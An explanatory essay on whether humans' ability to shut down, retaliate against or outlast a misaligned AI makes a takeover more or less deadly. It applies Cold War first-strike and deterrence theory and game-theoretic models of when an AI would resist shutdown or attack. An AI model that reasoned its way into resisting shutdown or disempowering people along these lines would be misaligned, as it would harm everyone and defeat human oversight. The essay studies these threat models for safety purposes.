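# Does human capacity to resist make an AI takeover more or less lethal?

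## What is the disagreement about?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system gains effectively all power over the world against human wishes. People could resist by switching the system off, striking back at it, or holding out until it failed. The disagreement is about whether fewer people would die, or more, if humans were better at these things. There is a decent argument on each side, though fewer deaths seems the more natural assumption.

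An AI that runs in a dozen data centres might consider trying to seize power, knowing that its operators can cut the electricity and an air force can bomb the buildings. On one view, this protects people, because the AI would be shut off for good if the attempt went badly, and so it does better to keep working quietly. On the opposite view, it puts people in danger, because the AI is never safe while anyone can cut the power or order the bombing, and killing those people may be the surest way to remove the threat.

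People can agree that humans would threaten a hostile AI and still disagree about whether it would respond by killing them. The hopeful view starts from a point the philosopher Simon Goldstein makes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, that most conflicts do not end in war, because both sides lose something by fighting. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares is more pessimistic. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that people who have just built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another, which might be a problem for the first. He thinks that disposing of humanity would be easier than policing it forever, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" A commenter replied that even several superintelligent guards for every living person would take up a tiny share of such an AI's resources.

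### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users do not want. Developers can create one by accident because, as Goldstein explains, a modern AI system picks up its goals in training instead of having them written in directly. A goal that matched the designers' intentions in training can then lead to behavior they did not intend once the system is in use. A misaligned AI does not need to be malicious, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it does not need to be conscious either.

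An AI takeover occurs when a misaligned AI gains effectively all power against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a slightly narrower definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which excludes power that AIs acquire from people through deals the AIs mostly keep. It also treats the death toll as an open question, and guesses that about half of the people now alive would die.

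Such a system would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it didn't value its own survival. The standard explanation is a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) repeats: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". A robot switched off halfway to the kitchen can't fetch the coffee, and the same goes for nearly any other task that takes time.

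Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, turns this into a small sum. Let X* be what the AI would expect to achieve if nobody ever stepped in, v the probability that somebody does, and L the expected loss when they do. The AI then expects to achieve

X* − vL

and this falls as v rises, whatever the goal happens to be. There is a condition, though. The AI has to regard human intervention as a pure loss. One that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason to keep them around.

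Even where the condition holds, a reason to escape interference is not necessarily a reason to kill. Clark lists four things an AI could do about people who can override it: comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove them. It would choose among these based on the effort and risk each involves. Only removal requires force. An AI that quietly won over a few regulators and laboratory heads might take control without hurting anyone.

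Some also doubt how strong the motive is. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, so survival could help with one goal without helping with the whole set. A catastrophe would also be terrible for many goals, so an AI that avoids shutdown during a harmless task might still accept it when the alternative is disaster. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that getting from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity requires assuming that the AI sees full disempowerment as necessary for staying on. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Clark quotes, would not give better than even odds that an agent with randomly selected desires promotes its own survival.

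These are good objections to the claim that the coffee argument proves AIs will attack. The dispute about lethality rests on a weaker assumption, that an AI which is already misaligned and considering an attack will treat the chance of people shutting it down as one factor in its decision.

### Three ways to resist

Capacity to resist means what people can do to stop, punish or outlast a hostile AI. It comes in three kinds.

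- **Shutdown** is stopping the AI from running or from pursuing its goals, for instance by cutting the power to its data centres. Rendall and colleagues warn against relying on this one, since a superintelligent AI could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it plugged in.
- **Retaliation** is hitting back after an attack, for instance with missiles aimed at the AI's chip factories. People could also automate the response with a dead-man's switch, a device that retaliates if they are killed or lose control. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, is the usual model.
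- **Hardening** is making people and infrastructure harder to kill, disable or infiltrate. A waterworks whose pumps run without an internet connection is an example, and so is a stockpile of masks against an engineered pandemic.

Retaliation, hardening and an off-switch might each discourage an attack. Retaliation is deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, much as the threat of prison might keep a burglar away. Hardening is deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed, much as a lock on the door does. An off-switch could deter by denial if people can use it during an attack, and by punishment if they can use it only afterwards.

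The difference matters because punishment deters only an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change course to avoid it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) questions whether an uncontrolled AI would be such an adversary, particularly once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. Denial is less open to this doubt because it can stop an attacker that doesn't respond to threats.

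### Both claims in one formula

The same capability to resist can both deter an AI and provoke it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows how with a simple model.

An AI earns a reward r at every time step for as long as it runs. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p at each step, and after that it earns nothing. If it attacks, it pays a one-off cost C and then runs forever with no risk of shutdown. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. Attacking pays when

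γr / (1 − γ) − C > r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The left side is the value of attacking at once, and the right side is the value of never attacking. For a patient AI (γ = 0.99) with a 1% chance of shutdown per step, attacking is worth 99r − C and cooperating is worth about 50r. The AI therefore gains by attacking if it loses less than about 49 steps' worth of reward in the attack. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1%, cooperating is worth about 91r, and the AI gains by attacking only if it loses less than about 8 steps' worth. With no chance of shutdown, the AI never gains by attacking.

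So a higher p is a reason to attack and a higher C is a reason not to. Human resistance can raise both. If people build a better off-switch and show that they are ready to use it, they raise p. If the same switch makes a takeover harder to carry out, they also raise C, and the formula doesn't determine in general which effect is larger. Nuclear strategists have long faced a similar problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a standoff in which more damaging retaliation raises the threshold for a first strike and a better chance of disarming the opponent lowers it.

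Saklakov's model is about whether an AI attacks and nothing else. It assumes that every attack succeeds, and it does not count the dead.

### Deaths per attack and deaths overall

To count them, one has to separate the chance that an AI attacks, the chance that it wins, and the number who die either way. Over some fixed period,

expected deaths = P(attack) × [P(AI wins) × deaths if it wins + (1 − P(AI wins)) × deaths if it fails]

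where P(AI wins) is the chance of winning given that it attacks. The part in square brackets is the expected number of deaths per attack. Multiplying by P(attack) gives the expected number overall.

Resistance can change every term here, and the terms also depend on one another. An AI's odds of winning affect whether it attacks and may also affect how. If people can fight back, the AI may choose an attack that kills most or all of them over a limited one that disables human power but spares most people. Redwood Research expects a larger share of people to die when the AI is less powerful, for roughly this reason. A weaker AI would find it harder to ensure victory without killing more people.

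Here is an example with two imaginary worlds. None of the figures is an estimate.

| | Weak resistance | Strong resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 20% | 5% |
| Chance the AI wins if it attacks | 90% | 50% |
| Deaths if it wins | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Deaths if it fails | 100 million | 500 million |
| **Expected deaths per attack** | **910 million** | **2.25 billion** |
| **Expected deaths overall** | **182 million** | **about 113 million** |

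Strong resistance makes each attack more than twice as deadly, but it makes attacks so much rarer that fewer people die in expectation. "More or less lethal" can therefore refer to deaths per attack or to expected deaths overall. Someone who says that resistance makes a takeover attempt bloodier and someone who says that it saves lives could both be describing the right-hand column.

Some of the disagreement remains. Expected deaths are lower with strong resistance only because the chance of an attack falls so far, to 5%. The break-even point is about 8%, and at 10% expected deaths would be 225 million, more than with weak resistance. If the people who stress the AI's motive to remove threats are right, the chance of an attack might not fall at all.

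Making an AI less likely to win would usually save lives, but not always. Suppose an AI could take over while killing almost no one if nobody were able to stop it, but would otherwise fight a long war and lose. Resistance would then increase the deaths in that attack. People might well think resistance was still worthwhile. In the table, the chance of a takeover drops from 18% to 2.5%, and Redwood Research notes that a takeover would leave humans disempowered even if it did not wipe them out. But that benefit should be counted separately from deaths.

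### Which AIs the question is about

The disagreement matters most for AIs in what Goldstein describes as a wide "middle" range of power. These systems have conflicting goals, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans, which is enough for cyberattacks, biological or chemical terrorism, or drone attacks. An AI far below that range poses little risk to humanity. Strategic analysis is of little use for an AI far above it, because human resistance would hardly affect such an AI, much as ants' resistance hardly affects a person stepping on an anthill.

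Under the formula, a vastly superior AI wins with near certainty whatever people do, so resistance can do little to deter or threaten it. How many die then depends mostly on what it does with the world afterwards. A very weak AI almost never wins and, if it judges its odds correctly, has little reason to try. Off-switches and missiles could change the AI's decision in either direction between these extremes, where it can do terrible harm but people can still stop it. Rendall and colleagues also place the danger in this middle range. They argue that the only chance to stop a determined AI comes before it reaches superintelligence, and that if both sides know this, each may have an incentive to strike first even though both would rather cooperate.

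## When do weapons deter an attack, and when do they invite one?

For most of the Cold War, nuclear strategists worried that each superpower might have an incentive to strike first. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *Deterrence—From Cold War to Long War* (2008), Austin Long's RAND history of that work, quotes Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had so far been to win wars and must now be to avert them. Brodie thought the first step was to ensure that a country could retaliate if attacked.

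The RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter thought it was a dangerous mistake to assume that nuclear weapons deter war automatically. Many people believed this by the late 1950s, reasoning that if each side could destroy the other's cities, neither would dare to start a war.

### First strikes and second strikes

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depends on how many bombs a country could still use after an enemy attack, so a large arsenal does not necessarily deter anyone. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's ability to attack or retaliate. A country has second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive a first strike to retaliate.

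Wohlstetter took one of his examples from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack. Ten hydrogen bombs could do appalling damage, but only if some of the bombers survived to deliver them, and the Soviet Union would aim its missiles at the bombers. Wohlstetter put the chance of any one of them surviving at about one in a million, even if the Americans spread them over ten sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater.

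Survival was only one of six hurdles on his list. A retaliatory force also has to be affordable and reasonably safe from accidents in peacetime. Someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through, a step that automatic retaliation systems remove. The planes or missiles then have to reach enemy territory, get past its defences, and destroy their targets despite any shelters. If a force had an 80% chance of clearing each hurdle after the first, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of clearing them all. The attacker can also choose which hurdle to make harder. Missile submarines, for instance, are good at hiding, but an enemy could jam their communications or destroy the headquarters that sends their orders.

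Wohlstetter also denied that starting a nuclear war would always be suicidal. More than 20 million Soviet citizens died in the Second World War, and the country recovered. He thought Soviet planners might, in some circumstances, expect to lose far fewer people than that by striking first. Because "deterrence is a matter of comparative risks," as he put it, they would weigh those losses against the risks of waiting, such as a revolt that spread from their satellite states or an American attack.

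The incentive to attack is strongest when each side could destroy the other's forces by striking first. Wohlstetter likened this to a gun duel in an old Western, where whoever fires first is unharmed and the other will probably die. The gunmen might shoot even if neither hated the other. But if each knew that the other could still shoot back after being hit, both would have a good reason not to shoot.

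### Weapons that provoke

Some weapons could do enormous damage in a first strike but would be unlikely to survive one. In 1958 the United States was planning to put two such weapons in Europe, the Thor and Jupiter missiles. Their range was too short to reach the Soviet Union from America, so they had to be based near it. Wohlstetter estimated that Soviet forces could hit nearby bases with 50 to 100 times the explosive yield they could deliver to another continent. The missiles were also slow to launch, because they ran on liquid oxygen, which crews could not leave in them for long. If press reports were correct, the planned sites had no bomb-resistant shelters.

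The missiles were therefore poorly suited to retaliation, but they would have worked quite well in a surprise attack. Soviet leaders could reasonably wonder why anyone would want a weapon useful mainly for striking first. Wohlstetter believed that a democracy would not plan to strike first, but he still thought that a force like this, unable to strike back, "would tend to provoke rather than to deter general war". The United States put Jupiters in Italy and Turkey anyway. In 1962 it secretly promised to remove them from Turkey as part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

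In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described a more general problem, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. Those states respond with steps of their own, and the first state then feels less safe too. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), this can lead to war even between states with fundamentally compatible goals.

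For Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If attacking is easier and all preparations look alike, even a peaceful state may feel that it has to attack first. It can protect itself without alarming anyone if defending is easier and its defences are recognisable.

By this standard, the early Polaris missile submarine was a reassuring weapon. It was hard to find, so its owner did not need to fire early. Its missiles carried small warheads and were not very accurate. Wohlstetter counted this as a drawback because shelters might protect the targets, but it also made Polaris less threatening, since the missiles were of little use for destroying enemy missiles in their silos.

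Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a larger advantage for the attacker always makes things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, as Jervis would expect. It is lowest when attackers have a moderate advantage and somewhat higher when that advantage is very large, even though war is still likely then.

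### Fear of the other side's fear

A gunman who does not want to shoot might still shoot because he thinks the other man is about to. The other man might be about to shoot only because he fears the same thing. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side feared the other's fear. In particular, he asked whether this could happen to two rational players who both understood the situation.

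In a toy model with invented numbers, each side has a 5% chance of attacking for reasons of its own. That chance rises by half a point for every percentage point of danger it sees from the other side. The first 5% then adds 2.5 points, those add another 1.25, and so on until each side has a 10% chance of attacking. If the response is nine-tenths of a point instead of half, each side ends up at 50% because it is more nervous, even though it is no more hostile.

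Nervousness can do this through warning systems. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling noted that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more can make both errors rarer, but on a given budget, reducing one usually increases the other. A country that expects to lose everything in a surprise attack will tend to treat an unclear signal as an attack. An opponent that knows this has more to fear as well.

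A country with second-strike capability can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Schelling's 1960 essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War* appeared in Air Force Magazine with an introduction that called for forces that need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory". The US Air Force had already adopted one such precaution, the "fail-safe" procedure that Wohlstetter describes. Bombers took off after a serious warning but turned back unless they received a specific order to continue, so a crew whose radio failed during a false alarm would return to base.

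Wohlstetter admitted that protecting weapons by keeping forces on alert, spreading them out and moving them around would make a deliberate attack less likely but an accidental war somewhat more likely. He thought some deterrent strategies risked accidents much more than others, and that planners should choose accordingly.

Fear can lead a side to attack preemptively, because it thinks the enemy is about to strike, or preventively, because it thinks the balance of power is turning against it and would rather fight now than later. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to invade. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon at the time and Israel wanted to stop it from getting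 one.

More time and better information can stop a preemptive attack by showing that an alarm is false. They might do nothing to stop a preventive one, because a state can be sure that its rival plans no attack this year and still worry about what the rival will be able to do in ten years. Second-strike capability helps with both problems. It removes the need to fire at the first alarm, and it makes a stronger rival less frightening, provided the forces stay hard to destroy.

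### When does a first strike pay?

The nuclear part of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* puts this reasoning into a formula. Let V be the value of the prize if a first strike succeeds, and π the chance that it disarms the opponent. If it doesn't, the opponent retaliates and the attacker suffers damage D. The attacker also pays a sunk cost I for acting, whether or not the strike works. Attacking is therefore worth

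πV − (1 − π)D − I

The paper sets the value of waiting at roughly zero, because in a stable standoff the side that waits survives and nothing changes. A first strike then pays when

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π

The table shows how large the prize has to be when I = 1.

| Chance that the strike disarms the opponent (π) | Threshold if retaliation costs 100 | Threshold if retaliation costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
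| 0.9 | about 12 | about 23 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 1,810 |

Doubling the damage from retaliation roughly doubles the threshold, but making the retaliatory force harder to destroy raises it far more. Lowering π from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the threshold more than eightfold, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it about 75-fold. A country with a huge, exposed arsenal (D = 200, π = 0.9) is a tempting target for anyone who values the prize at more than 23, whereas with half the firepower, well hidden (D = 100, π = 0.1), the threshold would be 910. If the formula carries over to a hostile AI, how much damage people could do to it matters less than whether their means of doing so would survive its first move.

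The formula leaves out the gun duel, because it treats waiting as safe. Adding the danger of waiting is easy, although the paper does not do it. Suppose a side that waits has a chance f of being attacked and would then lose L. Waiting is now worth −fL instead of zero, and a first strike pays when

V > [I + (1 − π)D − fL] / π

With π = 0.5 and D = 100 as before, and L = 100, the threshold is 102 if the side has no fear of attack. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the other side will strike, the threshold drops to 22. At 51% the threshold reaches zero, so the side would attack even if its only gain was to avoid being hit first.

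Powerful but exposed weapons make this worse in three ways. They are easy to destroy, which raises π for the opponent. Their owner may have to use them early or lose them, which raises f. They would also do great damage in a first strike, which raises L. The same warheads on a hidden submarine mainly raise D. They could still be used in a first strike, but their owner has no need to hurry.

The paper's main subject is a race between two developers to build artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The damage term drops out in this race because a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system would harm the loser as much as the winner, so neither developer can escape it by holding back. When the loser of the race gets nothing, the threshold for deploying falls to I/π, where π is now the chance that the system is safe. With I = 1 and π = 0.5, the threshold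 is 2, compared with 102 in the nuclear case, and it stays at 2 however severe the catastrophe would be.

This result assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway. If one developer's restraint made the other more patient, waiting would reduce the danger and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. More generally, making a punishment worse gives people no extra reason to hold back if they expect to suffer just as much either way.

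### Measuring the temptation

In the 1980s, RAND analysts tried to measure how tempting a first strike would be with the weapons the superpowers actually had. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler compared how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. In *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Kent and Thaler turned this comparison into a method for judging whole nuclear forces. They count a situation as stable when neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first.

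A simple index of this kind divides a country's losses if it strikes first by its losses if it is struck first. If those losses are 60 and 100, the ratio is 0.6 and the country has a strong reason to hurry. If they are 95 and 100, the ratio is 0.95 and it has little to gain from hurrying. An index for the whole standoff has to include both countries' ratios, because one nervous side is enough to start a war. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university course notes, uses subtraction instead and calls the difference a country's "penalty for waiting to strike second".

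Like Saklakov's model, these measures leave out how many people a war would kill. A standoff in which each side would lose 95 by striking first and 100 by striking second looks very stable, while one in which they would lose 6 and 10 looks unstable, even though war in the first case would be a catastrophe that did about ten times the damage.

Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. They also concluded that simply cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it. The types of weapon and how they were based mattered more than the totals.

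Schelling had seen the same problem decades earlier. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he wrote that thinking about surprise attack could lead to a "downright reversal" of the usual views on disarmament. In his example, a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack in order to retaliate, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs 200 to bring it down to 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs two for each target, or 800. If it has 800, the attacker needs three for each, or 2,400. An equal limit of 200 missiles therefore leaves both countries on the edge of losing their deterrent, while an equal limit of 800 would leave the attacked country with 400 missiles after an all-out attack. The higher limit is safer against surprise attack, but many more people would die if the missiles were ever used.

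The number of warheads on each missile matters too. An attacker might destroy a missile carrying ten warheads with one or two of its own, but it has to use at least one to destroy a missile carrying a single warhead. Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that the US government's 2010 review of nuclear policy supported putting single warheads on land-based missiles to reduce both sides' incentives to strike first. Wohlstetter had made a similar point about money. A missile that cost perhaps $16 million could destroy an unprotected bomber squadron that cost about half a billion dollars over five years. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's advantage at ten to one or better.

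Purely protective equipment can also be destabilising. A missile shield that a full attack would overwhelm might work well against the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike destroyed the rest. Owning such a shield therefore makes striking first more attractive, and the opponent knows it. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) thought that the superpowers could build defences against accidental launches and attacks by third countries without undermining stability, provided those defences were not too strong. They judged that the first phase of the planned American system seemed too strong.

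### How well does the theory fit the Cold War?

The superpowers never fought a nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. There was only one Cold War, and for much of it the conditions that were supposed to keep the peace did not exist. The course notes on the nuclear balance date mutual deterrence only from 1968. Before that, they list an American monopoly until 1952, a "delicate balance" until 1961 and then American superiority. In each of these periods, at least one side had what the notes class as a "preclusive" first-strike capability, roughly the power to prevent effective retaliation, but nobody used it.

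The formula is consistent with the absence of war, because even a strike with a 90% chance of success is worth launching only if the gain is large enough. Perhaps neither government thought destroying the other was worth very much, or perhaps leaders feared even a handful of surviving bombs far more than the strategists did. Moral revulsion and luck are also possible explanations. We can't tell from the absence of war which explanation is right.

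The historian Francis Gavin (2026) raises different complaints in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. He points out that the United States pursued stability and coercion at the same time, and that Schelling recommended both. In July 1961 President Kennedy read a memo from Schelling about West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany and which Western troops could not hold against the surrounding forces. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should use them to raise the risk for the Soviet Union, not to win the battle. Gavin reads this as advice to be ready to launch a demonstration strike on Soviet territory.

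Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, thought demonstration strikes would escalate. If one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and the first would reply with twelve. Eventually somebody would decide that the real point was to gain the advantage of a first strike. He called it "a mug's game". Nitze seems to have been right, even on the strategists' own terms. A demonstration strike is supposed to frighten the other side into backing down, but fear of a larger attack makes preemption attractive.

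Gavin also thinks that the strategists oversimplified the history of surprise attacks and arms races. He finds it unclear how hard stability is to achieve, or whether it is always desirable. He questions whether the United States could keep its promises to defend distant allies while accepting that a nuclear war would destroy it too. He also argues that pursuing stability between the superpowers could undermine efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. An ally that doubts whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend it may want nuclear weapons itself.

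These are good reasons to doubt that secure retaliatory forces kept the peace by themselves. They are much weaker reasons to doubt the narrower claim that exposed forces give both sides a reason to hurry. That claim rests mainly on the logic of the gun duel, which Nitze's objection also relies on.

It is also unclear how far the superpowers followed the theory. Gavin accepts that it was arguably the basis for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But the American armed forces never settled for only being able to destroy Soviet cities in retaliation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* quotes General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the US bomber and missile force, who doubted that mutual assured destruction was ever "a military-espoused doctrine". The military wanted more flexible plans, so the Cold War is not evidence of how two purely retaliatory forces would have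 behaved.

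## Does an off-switch give an AI reason to strike first?

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that humans and a misaligned AI would be in much the same position as the gunmen in Wohlstetter's duel, and they count switching the AI off as a form of attack.

Their argument starts with the law, which treats an AI as the property of the company that made it. The company can delete the AI at will and will often want to, because an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. If the AI resists, perhaps by copying itself to other servers, the government will probably take the company's side. A misaligned AI that understands this can expect people to shut it down or retrain it, and either would stop it from achieving its goals.

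A company that replaces its AI gets the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI fights back. Companies may therefore use their off-switches more readily than is good for the rest of humanity.

### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each player either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack is anything that keeps the other player from pursuing its goals. Human attacks include shutting the AI down, retraining it and controlling it completely. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

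| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, so attacking is its dominant strategy. The same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they left one another alone.

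Salib and Goldstein at one point describe mutual conflict as the worst possible result for everyone involved. In their numbers, mutual conflict has the lowest total, 2,000, but the worst result for either player is 0, which a player gets by not attacking while the other attacks.

The AI has two reasons to attack in this game. If humans are going to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If they aren't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back, because attacking gives it the resources that humans are using. An off-switch creates only the first reason, so the AI would still attack if people gave up the switch and had no other means of attack.

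In Saklakov's model, by contrast, the AI can gain by attacking only if people might shut it down. Whether giving up the off-switch would bring peace therefore depends on whether the AI wants anything from a takeover besides staying on.

### What the game assumes

The payoffs rest on four assumptions. First, a successful attacker can use the resources that the loser would have used. Second, attacking uses up weapons, causes collateral damage and risks a counterattack. Third, offence has the advantage, so attacking is better than defending. Fourth, when both sides attack, they destroy more than a single attacker would.

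*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states some further simplifications. Humanity acts as one player and faces a single AI. Each side knows the other's payoffs, and both choose rationally, simultaneously and only once. The AI is strong enough that it might win, but it is not certain to.

The advantage to offence matters most. It is why a player that ignores an attacker gets 0, and much of why a lone attacker gets as much as 5,000. If people could absorb an attack and then switch the AI off anyway, they would get more than 0 and the AI would get much less than 5,000. An off-switch that survives an attack therefore changes these payoffs. But if the off-switch works only when people use it first, both sides have good reason to act quickly.

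### An AI with nothing left to lose

Salib and Goldstein think threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, because humans already want to disempower or destroy it permanently. An AI that expects this has no worse penalty to fear. They cite the economist George Stigler, who made a similar point about capital punishment. If the penalty for robbery is death, a robber has no extra reason to spare the witnesses, because the penalty for murder can't be any worse.

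The first-strike threshold from nuclear strategy makes this more precise. With the danger of waiting included, a first strike pays when

V > [I + (1 − π)D − fL] / π

For an AI, V is the value of a successful takeover, π the chance that the attack succeeds, and I the cost of trying. D is what the AI loses if the attack fails, L is what it loses if people shut it down while it is behaving itself, and f is the chance that they do. If people respond to a failed attack by shutting the AI down, which they might have done anyway, then D = L and the condition becomes

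V > [I + (1 − π − f)L] / π

The answer now depends on the sign of (1 − π − f). The thresholds below assume that I = 1 and that an attack has an even chance of success (π = 0.5).

| Chance of shutdown if the AI behaves (f) | Threshold if shutdown costs it 100 | Threshold if shutdown costs it 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62 | 122 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | −58 | −118 |

When good behavior usually keeps the AI running, making shutdown worse for the AI deters it from attacking. If the AI has a 50% chance of being shut down despite behaving well, how bad shutdown is makes no difference to its decision, much as the size of a catastrophe makes no difference to the rival developers in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. At 80%, the AI attacks even if it gains nothing from a takeover beyond avoiding shutdown, and making shutdown worse gives it more reason to attack. If shutdown were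 certain and meant a loss of 100 to the AI, it would attack with any chance of success above 1%.

Salib and Goldstein's claim is right about an AI that sees no future for itself, but too strong for misaligned AIs in general. An AI that thinks good behavior gives it an 80% chance of staying on has a lot to lose by striking first. The incentive also depends on how far ahead the AI's goals extend. Companies routinely retire old software, so an AI that cares about the next thousand years may regard shutdown as almost certain, while one that wants to finish a project by Friday may not care about being shut down after that. An AI might also lose very little from retirement if its replacement will pursue similar goals.

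Salib and Goldstein seem to accept something like this later in the same article, when they write that an off-switch that worked only some of the time could still keep the expected losses from conflict high. That passage is about AIs that have legal rights and can expect to keep operating. The same switch can deter them without deterring an AI that expects to be shut down whatever it does.

### All or nothing

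Salib and Goldstein also argue that neither side would stop at a small attack. An AI that killed one chief executive for trying to shut it down would face reprisals from a much larger group of people. People who disabled an AI only temporarily should also expect it to retaliate. This gives each side a reason to disempower the other permanently, which is why the game has no option for a minor attack.

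The possibility of a counterattack makes attacking riskier, which gives the AI a reason to hold back. But it also gives an AI that does attack a reason to make the attack total, because any survivors might hit back.

An example with invented numbers shows how these two effects interact. Suppose a takeover is worth 50 to an AI. It could launch a limited attack and accept the expected damage from a counterattack, or launch a thorough attack, which reduces its gain by 30 but leaves nobody able to respond. If the expected damage is 10, the AI chooses the limited attack and comes out 40 ahead. If people improve their ability to hit back so that the expected damage is 40, the AI switches to the thorough attack and comes out 20 ahead. Raising the expected damage further, to 400, doesn't change the AI's choice, because the thorough attack still prevents the counterattack and leaves the AI 20 ahead.

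The threat of a counterattack therefore deters an AI by at most the amount it would lose in preventing one. If the AI lost 60 instead of 30 by attacking thoroughly, an expected loss of 400 from a counterattack would deter it completely, because neither kind of attack would be worth launching. People need a way to hit back that an AI could not remove just by being more ruthless.

The argument that attacks would be total has two weak points. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the first, which is that either side might be unable to mount a devastating second strike. An AI that expected only feeble resistance after its attack would have less reason to be thorough. The second is that an AI might permanently disempower people without killing them, since people who have lost their weapons, communications and access to data centres may be unable to counterattack. Fear of a counterattack gives an AI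 a reason to remove human power, but it is a reason for mass killing only if killing is the easiest or surest way to do that.

### Assurance and chicken

Salib and Goldstein say that humans and AIs could be in a game of assurance or a game of chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest to escape.

Changing one payoff for both players is enough to produce either alternative. Suppose each side would get only 2,500 from a lone attack, perhaps because the fighting would wreck power stations that both need. This gives an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace, worth 3,000, and attacks only if it is sufficiently afraid that the other will.

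With the 5,000 restored, the game becomes chicken if a side that gives in without a fight gets 1,500 instead of 0. Humans might, for instance, keep a copy of the AI and run it again, and the AI might leave people some land and electricity. Open war, at 1,000, is then worse for either side than giving in. Each side would still like to attack an opponent that won't fight, but it backs down if it expects the other to attack. The table shows the AI's payoffs in each game, and the human payoffs are the same.

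| Game | AI's payoff from a lone attack | AI's payoff if humans attack and it does not | The AI attacks if it thinks the chance of a human attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5,000 | 0 | anything at all |
| Assurance | 2,500 | 0 | above about 33% |
| Chicken | 5,000 | 1,500 | below 80% |
| Both changes together | 2,500 | 1,500 | it never attacks |

If people show that they are ready to use the off-switch, an attack becomes more likely in the assurance game and less likely in the game of chicken, but no more or less likely in the original prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about whether off-switches deter or provoke an attack may arise because people have different games in mind. Which game applies depends on whether the AI would be better off after a successful takeover than in peacetime, and whether it would rather lose a war than accept shutdown.

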